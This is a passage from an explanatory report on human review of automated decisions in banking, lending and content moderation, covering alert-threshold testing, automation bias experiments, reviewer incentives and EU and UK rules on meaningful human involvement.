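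The test gives a clear answer when every reasonable estimate of a report's value leads to the same decision. At U.S. Bank's 50% yield, and with the example's costs, each report would have cost $200 to find. That would be too much only if telling the authorities about suspicious transactions, which averaged about $208,000 per report in the look-back, was worth less than $200. At a 2% yield, the decision depends on whether a report is worth more than $5,000, and sampling more alerts won't settle a disagreement about that.

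Samples also have to be large enough. If 16 of 200 sampled alerts lead to reports, the true share is probably between about 5% and 13%, which is above the 4% that justifies an investigation in the example. If only four do, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%, and the bank can't tell whether investigations are justified. If the sample yield stayed at 2%, the bank would need to sample around 1,000 alerts to be reasonably sure that the true share was below 4%.

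Good results just below the threshold don't prove that all lower-scoring alerts are harmless. The SEC's findings show that a score can rank some kinds of case much too low, so a bank should sample each kind of alert separately, at several distances below the threshold. The test also covers only transactions the software examines. U.S. Bank let non-customers send money from its branches through a large money-transfer company, but those transfers never entered its monitoring system and so were never scored. A look-back at six months of transfers through that company found more than $12 million in suspicious transactions. Finding such gaps takes random audits of all transactions, whether or not the software scores them.

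A test can also miss small sums that have a common cause. One of Block's reports concerned $1.6 million that 91 people had moved through 16,811 accounts, or about $95 per account. An investigator who sampled a few of those accounts might well have cleared them all.

The people who test a threshold need some independence from those who would pay for any extra staff the test shows are needed. Years after the OCC first asked U.S. Bank for an independent check of its monitoring software, the bank had the employee who managed the software prepare its validation. The 2024 order requires Bank of America to document how it sets and adjusts its thresholds, test them periodically and have someone independent validate them. Its board must also receive a written account of every instance in which a faulty threshold kept potentially suspicious activity from further review. A bank could also decide, before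 it draws a sample, what yield will require it to lower the threshold and hire people to handle the extra alerts.

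## Automation bias among reviewers

A firm with enough reviewers can still get little from them if they approve whatever the software proposes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows that the output is wrong. It threatens the fifth assumption behind tiered review, that reviewers judge independently of the machine and better than it does.

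### What counts as automation bias

Suppose a lender's software recommends declining an applicant because it recorded her monthly income as €1,200, but her file contains a payslip for €2,100. An underwriter shows automation bias if they read the payslip, notice the difference and still decline her because they assume the software had information they lack.

An underwriter who never opens the payslip because the software has been right all month reaches the same decision through inattention. Psychologists call this complacency, and it can be a sensible way to save time if the software is nearly always right.

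Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards the first number they see, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. If software estimates a loan applicant's chance of default at 40%, an underwriter who would have said 10% on her own may read the whole file carefully and still settle on 25%.

Other problems make people ignore the software. In alert fatigue, a fraud analyst who has closed 95 false alerts may close the next one, a real fraud, without reading it. In algorithm aversion, someone who has seen the software make a mistake stops trusting it, even though it is still more accurate than they are. People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, whether or not software advises them.

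These problems need different remedies. Showing the payslip next to the recommendation would help the underwriter who doesn't open files, but not the one who read the payslip and still deferred to the recommendation. Cutting false alerts would help the tired analyst, but it could make complacency worse, because people have less reason to check a more reliable machine.

Most experiments record only the final answer, so they show that people relied too much on a machine but not why. Researchers also use terms loosely, applying both "automation bias" and "anchoring bias" to over-reliance in general, as Wang and Baiocchi (2026) note in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*.

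### Why it is hard to see

If 98% of a machine's decisions are right, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time. The table compares four hypothetical reviewers who each check the same 1,000 decisions, 20 of which are wrong.

| Reviewer | Mistakes caught | Correct decisions reversed | Total reversals | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
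| Hit and miss | 10 | 10 | 20 | 98.0% |
| Careful | 15 | 5 | 20 | 99.0% |
| Suspicious | 15 | 40 | 55 | 95.5% |

A manager can't use accuracy alone to tell the reviewer who approves everything from the one who catches half the mistakes, or the number of reversals alone to tell the hit-and-miss reviewer from the careful one. The suspicious reviewer catches as many mistakes as the careful one but leaves the decisions worse overall than the machine's own. To tell all four apart, a firm needs to measure both the share of the machine's mistakes that a reviewer catches and the share of its correct decisions that she reverses.

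Software is less reliable in a review band because the band is for uncertain cases, but automation bias remains a problem there. In the first section's table, 330 of the 400 posts in the band were harmless. A reviewer who left all 400 up would be right 82.5% of the time but miss all 70 violations.

High agreement with a machine is weak evidence of automation bias. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures for RisCanvi, which rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials may be rubber-stamping its ratings, but a high-risk rating can be reasonable for someone who is much more likely than average to reoffend, even if they probably won't, and the system may be right about nearly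 everyone it rates as low-risk. Officials also don't see the 18% figure when they use the system, and a second person must validate any change they make to a rating, which makes agreeing easier.

### Monitors who correct the wrong forecasts

An experiment can separate deference to machines from deference to advice in general by giving people the same advice from a machine and a person. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict US high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject. They chose between advice from a statistical model and from another person, knowing that each was off by 15 to 20 points on average. The two sources never differed by more than two points on the same student. The advice automatically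 became the prediction for 108 participants, while the other 184 could change it.

Those who could change the advice made slightly worse predictions, which were off by 18.0 points on average, compared with 17.4 for the group that couldn't. They changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not rubber-stamping, but they intervened less when the advice was worst. When it was off by at least 26 points, they changed it 60% of the time and by 9.6 points, compared with 64% of the time and 11.3 points for smaller errors.

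These results show that human monitors can fail, but they are weak evidence of automation bias. Participants changed the model's advice as often as the human advice. When they changed it, they moved the human advice only about 0.9 points further, so advice from the model had little extra influence. The advice was badly wrong when a student did much better or worse than the nine facts suggested. Participants had only those nine facts, so unlike a reviewer with a payslip in the file, they had no separate evidence to contradict the recommendation.

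A reviewer who has only the information the model had may therefore add errors instead of removing them. She may also be more confident in the result. Participants who could change the model's advice rated their confidence at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who couldn't. They were also more willing to use the model, choosing it 73% of the time compared with 66%.

### Checking an AI's figures against a table

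*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which reviewers could see the evidence that contradicted any wrong figure. The researchers showed 2,784 US crowd workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves. They measured performance on the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong, so someone who accepted everything would have scored 43%. Participants averaged between 66% and 68%.

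Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. One table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the accounting rules, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Content moderators would probably show a similar pattern, because a moderator can see at once that a flagged "weapon" is a kitchen knife but may not know that the rules allow a news outlet to quote a threat.

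Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who could reject a figure with one click, but this difference disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics. So extra work does discourage people from disagreeing, but whether that does harm depends on which error is worse. It probably does harm if a missed violation is four times as bad as a wrong removal.

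Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and those who viewed it favorably missed more errors and were less accurate. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching reviewers to distrust software would help. The experiment is also weak evidence about vigilance when mistakes are rare, because more than half the figures were wrong.

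### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether people would resist a discriminatory AI system. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany did timed sums and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to return. They served as the job and loan applicants. The researchers then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, who each chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned more if an applicant they picked had done more sums or returned more money.

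A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "fair" model that ignored both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the generic model and the fair model, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model from discriminating. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. German and Italian participants preferred applicants of their own nationality, and some professionals overrode the fair model to suit such preferences. Reviewers can therefore fail to correct a model's bias and also introduce their own.

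Automation bias may not be the main reason professionals followed the generic lending model. That model was right about 92% of the time in the researchers' checks, compared with 85% for the fair one, so professionals whose pay depended on the result had a reason to follow it. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, at least for reviewers whom a firm pays for performance without giving them clear guidance on overrides.

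### Loan officers at work

Several experiments that lenders ran with their own staff had more encouraging results. In the field experiment "The Power of Disagreement", Tian Lu of Arizona State University studied loan officers who received recommendations from an accurate algorithm. Some could also see the main factors behind each recommendation. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says that following the algorithm was usually the right choice, and that the gains came from the few cases where officers corrected its mistakes.

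Officers did best when they overrode recommendations that seemed to conflict with the factors listed for them. For example, the software might recommend declining an applicant while listing her steady repayments and low debt as the main factors. Showing officers the factors did not make them disagree with the software much more often, but they were right more often when they did. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Officers who disagreed too often made decisions worse, as the suspicious reviewer in the table did. Lu describes the direction of these effects but not their size, so a lender can't tell from the interview whether the gains would cover the cost of the officers' time.

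Explanations seem to work best when loan evaluators also have plenty of other information to compare them with. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Loan decisions improved significantly when evaluators had both extensive information about the applicant and the machine's explanation, and gender bias fell.

Letting experienced staff adjust a score can also help. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies credit scores to lenders and gave a random half of the lenders a slider for adjusting the machine's score. The other lenders relied mainly on the unadjusted score. The results were consistent with discretion improving lending decisions.

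Lenders' staff often have information that the software lacks. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. Officers added more profit when they collected and used more information that doesn't fit into a form ("soft" information), such as an impression of how well an owner runs her shop. They added less when they were mentally tired or distrusted algorithms. The study used company records rather than random assignment, so tired officers may also have had harder cases.

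*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result in medicine. In an experiment with professional radiologists, AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but information about the patient's context did.

Fraud analysts are in a good position by this standard, because they can call the customer and get information the model doesn't have. An analyst can use an explanation such as "new device, unusual country" to decide what to ask. If she doesn't call, she could also be persuaded by that explanation to block an honest traveller's payment.

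Moderators usually work from much the same content as the classifier and have less time than loan officers, but they can add knowledge of the language, the country and the rules. They don't always defer to automated findings. Moderators at Meta overturned most of the findings that the cross-check ranker sent them, but they knew that the queue existed to catch mistakes. A moderator whose queue consists of suspected violations expects the posts to break the rules, which may bias her toward finding that they do.

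### Whether experts are less prone to it

Many experiments on automation bias use crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer. Experts doing familiar work may be less prone to the bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of the latter had experts doing tasks that matched their jobs. The nine that found the bias mostly used crowd workers or gave experts unfamiliar tasks, and the few with experts on familiar tasks found much weaker evidence of it.

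Nine studies are few to draw conclusions from, and the survey's breakdown of them adds up to ten. The studies also differed in more than expertise. Many that found the bias asked people to predict the future, such as whether an offender would commit another crime, which is harder than judging what is already in front of them. Underwriters also make predictions, so they may be more prone to the bias than moderators, however experienced they are. A study with few experts can also miss a real effect.

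*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test with experts, covering 19,545 applicants to a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 with each application. The researchers built two models of about equal accuracy and showed the officers one model's score, chosen at random. The models disagreed on 14,305 applicants, by about two points on average, so the researchers could fairly compare similar applicants who happened to get the higher or the lower score.

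Showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the margin of error extends to roughly 1.1 points, so the higher score may have raised an applicant's chances by as much as about a quarter. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university used the score to direct their attention rather than to recommend a decision. A moderator who sees "violation, 0.93" above a post gets a much stronger hint about what to decide.

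Lee and colleagues also summarise earlier studies of professionals. Staff who screened calls to a US child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In another study of call screeners, human judgement reduced the racial gap in investigations from 20% to 9%. But in Kentucky, where a risk score set a default bail recommendation, judges overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

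Experts therefore seem less likely to follow a machine blindly, but their independence doesn't guarantee better decisions. They also don't do most first-line review. A platform's specialist tier resembles the experts in these studies, but its first tier, with thousands of contractors working to a time limit, may have more in common with the crowd workers.

### What happens after months of use

Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment judged 20 cases, and those in Beck and colleagues' experiment judged ten. A working reviewer may judge that many in half an hour, and may do so every day for years. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the tool.

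The immediate effect of a tool is what it does for someone using it for the first time. The habituation effect is how much that changes with long use, and the total effect is the sum of the two. The skilling effect is how someone used to the tool does without it, compared with someone who never had it.

Suppose analysts catch 60% of frauds without a tool and 75% on their first day with it. After a year, they have come to trust it and catch only 55%. The immediate effect is a gain of 15 percentage points and the habituation effect is a loss of 20, so their catch rate ends up 5 points lower than it was without the tool. A one-day trial would have measured only the gain. If the tool then goes down and they catch only 50% without it, the skilling effect is a loss of 10 points, which matters to a bank that relies on its analysts during outages.

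Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all of these by staggering the dates on which reviewers get and lose the tool, while some reviewers always have it and others never do. A large platform could do this fairly easily because it regularly adds reviewers and updates its tools.

### Judging before seeing the score

The most obvious remedy is to hide the system's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who judged three criminal cases from witness statements. In the third case, a supposed AI gave an assessment that contradicted what the statements clearly indicated. Of the participants who judged before seeing the assessment, 66% got this case right, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first.

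The advantage largely disappeared when the first group then saw the AI's view and had to confirm or change it. At that step, 43% of them gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A second experiment had a similar result. It involved 260 people and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. After seeing the AI's view, 31% of those who had judged first and 30% of the others were right about all three.

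The AI's wrong advice mostly made people unsure. In the first experiment, only 17% adopted its mistake, while about 45% chose "medium probability of guilt", the option between the right answer and the AI's. A moderator who must either remove a post or leave it up has no middle option, so the experiment doesn't show which she would choose.

Asking the same person to reconsider therefore wastes much of the benefit. A firm could instead keep the first judgement and send the case to a specialist if that judgement conflicts with the software's. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar process, in which a person judges first, the AI's output serves as a second opinion and someone else resolves disagreements.

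Hiding the score can also make reviewers less accurate when the machine is right. In the first experiment, 63% of participants who had seen the AI's view got both of the other cases right, compared with 35% of those who hadn't. If the two cases were independent, this means about 79% and 59% accuracy per case. On these figures, withholding the AI's view entirely would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong at least two times in five. The second experiment found no significant loss of accuracy, so the true loss may be much smaller. Reviewers also need more time to form their own view, so the method suits account bans and large loans better than spam.

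In a tiered system, reviewers who can't see the software's score still know that the software sent them the case. If most cases in a queue are suspected violations, a case's presence there hints at what the software concluded. Mixing in some ordinary posts would weaken that hint.

### Planting known errors

A firm can measure what share of mistakes a reviewer catches by planting cases in which the software's recommendation is deliberately wrong. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. A reviewer who sees 200 decisions a day, 2% of them wrong, meets about four real mistakes, and nobody knows which they are. If the firm plants 100 errors over a few months and she catches 60, her true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If it plants only 30 and she still catches 60% of them, the range is about 42% to 78%.

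The planted errors must resemble real ones. In Beck and colleagues' task, people caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors that required knowing the rules, so a firm that planted only mistyped figures would have overestimated how many errors people catch. The firm also needs cases where the recommendation is known to be right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Decisions on these test cases should not reach real customers.

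It is easier to measure reviewers' vigilance than to raise it. Beck and colleagues showed half their participants three incorrect figures first and the other half three correct ones, but this had no meaningful effect on how either group handled the next seven. However, they didn't tell participants about the errors they had missed. A reviewer who soon learns that she approved a planted error may well check more carefully afterwards. Too many planted errors, though, could teach her to distrust software that is usually right. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which an algorithm's early mistakes led people to rely on it too little later.

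### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only by catching mistakes the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer catches half of the machine's mistakes, and an objection from either is enough to reopen a case. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75% of the mistakes. If they miss the same cases because they trusted the same misleading score, they still catch only 50%.

If two reviewers both saw the automated score, their agreement would look like confirmation even though the score could have influenced both. Beck and colleagues warn that studies of AI-suggested labels may overestimate label quality when they measure it by annotator agreement, because all the annotators have seen the same suggestion. The second reviewer should therefore see neither the score nor the first reviewer's decision.

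Reviewing everything twice would halve a team's capacity, which few teams could absorb. A firm could have a second person review a random sample to measure how much the first reviewer misses, and otherwise reserve second opinions for cases where they are likely to matter. *Doubting AI Predictions* (De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski, 2022) proposes a way to choose those cases. The method is for algorithms that learn from experts' past judgements and merge their views into one recommendation. It predicts whether any of the experts would disagree with the recommendation and, if so, suggests one of them for a second opinion.

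Choosing experts who often disagree with the machine makes it less likely that every reviewer goes along with it, but it also favours people who disagree for bad reasons. For example, a moderator who clears every threat as a joke would rank highly if the firm considered only how often reviewers disagree. The firm would also have to check that the experts it chooses are right reasonably often when they disagree.

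### Paying for correct reversals

A reviewer who checks carefully gains nothing on most cases. If a proper check takes five minutes and the software is wrong 10% of the time, she finds a mistake every 50 minutes at best. If it is wrong 2% of the time, she finds one about every four hours. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models this problem formally, and in the model better AI gives people less reason to make an effort. A firm that improves its software could therefore make worse decisions overall. Rewards could restore some of the incentive to check carefully.

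There is little evidence that financial incentives make reviewers more accurate. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only £0.75, and most participants could expect not to get it. They may also have been doing their best already, but lacked knowledge of accounting rules that a bonus couldn't give them. Sele and Chugunova paid all their participants for accuracy, and those who could change the automated advice still made it less accurate.

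Bonuses can also change what information reviewers seek. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan had people act as loan officers on real $10,000 loans, with an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. So a lender that rewards staff only for repayment may discourage them from noticing discrimination.

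The better evidence comes from a lending company studied by Chen and colleagues, where officers' soft information was more valuable when the company judged them on loan quality as well as quantity. Reviewers whose only target is cases per hour have an incentive to agree with the automated decision.

If a firm only paid a bonus for reversals, reviewers would reverse everything, so it also has to deduct pay for wrong ones. The right amounts depend on how harmful each kind of error is. If a reviewer gains *w* for a correct reversal and loses *l* for a wrong one, she gains on average by reversing whenever the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds *l*/(*w* + *l*). The earlier weights put the threshold for removing a post at 20%, so a reviewer who takes down a post that the software left up should gain 4 if she is right and lose 1 if she is wrong. If she restores a post that the software removed,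 she should gain 1 if she is right and lose 4 if she is wrong, which sets the threshold at an 80% chance that the software was wrong. A platform that set gains and losses equal for all reversals would get too many restored posts and too few removals.

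## What the law counts as human review

Laws in the EU and Britain require a person to take part in some automated decisions, whether or not that person makes them more accurate. The person's role depends on the law. Data protection law requires someone to be involved before a decision has serious consequences, or to be available afterwards. The EU's rules for online platforms require human involvement in appeals, and its AI Act requires people to oversee the system as a whole.

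### Before a serious decision, or afterwards on request

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) treated this right as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it.

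The ban does not apply if a person plays more than a token part in the decision. It also has three exceptions, for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person affected, authorised by law, or made with her explicit consent. A firm that uses an exception must let her reach a human at the firm, give her side and contest the decision. A lender that relies on the contract exception may therefore not need an underwriter at the first tier, but it must have one for appeals.

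In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million for breaking this ban and not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and sometimes permanently deactivated them for persistently low ratings. *Automated decisions*, by CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' complaints, mentions a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed and, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, says its policies include human reviews.

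The Dutch authority counted a temporary suspension during an investigation as a decision because drivers lost income in the meantime. If the appeal fails, a bank that freezes an account based on a fraud score and has an analyst look at it the next day will be in a similar position.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans and gives those scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the case, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions.

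The Court disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

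So Article 22 can still apply when a person at the lender is involved in the decision. A Dutch government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, interprets the judgment to mean that a decision is automated if its outcome depends mainly on an automated probability, even when a person makes the final choice.

The Court didn't say how much reliance is too much. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court accepted the German court's description of how strong the reliance was. The share of low scores that lead to refusals is an imperfect measure of reliance, because an underwriter who reads the file may independently decide to refuse. Suppose two lenders each refuse 95 of 100 low-scoring applicants. Without seeing the score, underwriters would have refused 93 at the first lender and 60 at the second. The score changed the result for about two applicants at the first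 lender and 35 at the second.

A lender could measure this by hiding the score from underwriters in a random sample of files, much as the university study in the previous section varied the score that admissions officers saw. The judgment doesn't require this test, but its result would be better evidence than a count of agreements.

Selecting cases for review is easier to automate lawfully. The Dutch data protection authority advised that the tax, benefits and customs services may use software to select risky cases without a specific law permitting it, according to a parliamentary answer published by the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The selection must only prompt enquiries, any consequences must follow only after meaningful human handling, and other conditions apply. By the same reasoning, a money-laundering alert that only opens an investigation needs no person at the scoring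 tier, though the advice concerned public bodies.

Ordering a queue can affect people enough to count as an automated decision. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a hospital that uses predicted risk to triage patients. Without meaningful human involvement, that triage is an automated decision, because a patient's place in the queue may cause harm.

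### Britain's looser rule

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the ban in UK law by replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Firms may now automate most significant decisions, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still offer safeguards, including human intervention and a way to contest the decision.

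The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator proposes that the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
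- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The person should review every decision. If a bank freezes 1,000 accounts automatically and has staff check 50 of them, the other 950 freezes are still solely automated. The review must also come before the decision takes effect. An analyst who unfreezes an account after a complaint provides a safeguard, but the original freeze still counts as solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human review.

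The law may not cover a simple rule that a person set in advance. The ICO's example is a business that decides which payment cards to accept and has software apply the rule. A threshold on a fraud score would probably be covered, even if a manager chose it, because the score evaluates the customer.

These criteria are not final. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, from the law firm Kennedys, advises firms to watch for secondary legislation that defines "meaningful" involvement. More clarity would help, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

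### Complaints to platforms

Removing an ordinary post may not affect its author enough to trigger Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's Digital Services Act fills much of this gap. Article 20 lets users complain when a platform removes or restricts their content or suspends their account, and lets people who reported a post complain if the platform leaves it up. The first decision can be fully automated, but Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

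An automatic rejection like the one in the Al-Shifa case would fail this test for a user who complained under the Act. It is less clear how closely staff must supervise. If software proposed an answer to every complaint and staff checked a sample, no person would review most complaints. That is hard to reconcile with "not solely", but a platform could argue that its staff were supervising the process.

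Cost is a weak argument for that reading. Users made 165 million such appeals over roughly two years. If a person spent five minutes on each, all the platforms together would need about 4,300 full-time reviewers, less than a third of the number Meta alone had at its partner companies in 2022. Finding enough reviewers in every EU language would be harder.

### Oversight of the whole system

The AI Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The list exempts AI that detects financial fraud and doesn't cover ordinary content moderation.

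Under Article 14, the company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. The lender that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not require them to read each application. A lender could meet Article 14 with a small team that watches the overall pattern of decisions, but it would still have to satisfy Article 22 for each applicant.

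European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says these duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, rather than in August 2026 as first planned. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A firm that follows such a standard is presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, so lenders still had no official benchmark for adequate oversight.

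### What financial regulators expect

The EU's newer financial laws are more specific about human involvement. Under the 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, an applicant can ask for human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing. She can get an explanation, give her view and have the lender review the decision. The right applies even when the decision is only partly automated, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a token reviewer. From July 2027, EU anti-money-laundering rules will require meaningful human intervention when a bank uses automation to accept, refuse or drop a customer.

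The European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions. Banks should therefore expect to follow both.

US regulators have relied more on advice. FINRA's December 2025 report on AI agents and human review creates no new duties. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, whether a person or software made the decision, but no general federal rule entitles them to a human reviewer.

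The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions in November 2025. Firms would assess how much is at stake in each use of AI and adjust their controls, including human oversight, to match. The proposal is closer to the cost-based approach than a rule that requires a person for every decision of a certain kind, but it leaves more to the firm's judgement.

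### Three reviewers

None of these laws sets a minimum time for review, even for an underwriter who approves 400 automated loan refusals an hour, or one every nine seconds. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, says the right amount of time depends on the context, but less time makes the intervention less meaningful. It gives the example of a study of moderators at a large social network who had a few seconds for each item. According to the study, their presence partly served to suggest human agency "when there is actually very little".

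Nine seconds isn't enough to weigh an applicant's income, debts and explanation, so this underwriter would almost certainly fail the British criteria. A European court would also have good reason to treat the refusals as automated. A reviewer might be able to confirm in nine seconds that a picture contains nudity, but could seldom handle a complaint under the Digital Services Act that quickly, because the reviewer would have to read what the user wrote.

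Under all of these laws, a review does not count as human review if the reviewer is not allowed to depart from the score. Formal permission to do so may not be enough. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes an example from the EU's data protection supervisor. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Advisers could override it, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often stopped them from doing so effectively.

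Firms can also restrict overrides in one direction. The Dutch draft imagines an insurance intermediary that tells its assessors not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. They can change a decision on paper, but the instruction discourages the changes that would help the people the law protects. (The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).)

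An underwriter who sees only the applications that the machine declined can meet the legal standard for human review of those applications, provided she has enough time and authority and the lender hasn't yet told the applicants the outcome. The approvals are still automated. They can also count as significant decisions, since borrowers may get loans they can't afford or worse rates than they deserve, but lenders can often rely on the contract exception.

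This arrangement suits a law that protects the person the firm is deciding about. It doesn't help the victim of a fraud that the software let through, because the automated decision concerned the fraudster's payment. Data protection law therefore gives firms a reason to review false positives but little reason to look for false negatives. However, the Dutch draft suggests adding random cases that the algorithm didn't select, which would show a firm a few of the cases it misses.

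### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms.

1. Policymakers let algorithms into important decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects people only if the overseer can tell when the algorithm is wrong and will act on it.
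3. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. The experiments on automation bias support this step, and working conditions add to the problem. Green has made the point about the staff who review bans on Gmail accounts, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025): they have many cases and a tight schedule.
4. The condition therefore leaves the algorithm's faults in place while making it look safe. Agencies and vendors can also avoid responsibility, because there is a reviewer to blame.

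Step 3 is too strong as a general claim. Loan officers with extra information and an explanation of the score made better decisions than the software, and so did some child welfare screeners. The legal criteria of time, training, authority and access to the facts roughly match the conditions in which review has worked. But these criteria describe what goes into a review, and a reviewer can have all four and still make decisions worse.

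Step 4 depends on what would happen without the requirement. A useless reviewer does harm if the agency would otherwise have rejected a faulty algorithm, because the reviewer makes it acceptable. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the reviewer only wastes money. Lenders relied on credit scores long before the GDPR, and platforms can't moderate billions of posts by hand, so both would probably use algorithms without the requirement. Green's worry is more convincing for new uses, such as AI agents that move customers' money, where a promise of human approval may persuade a bank or regulator to agree.

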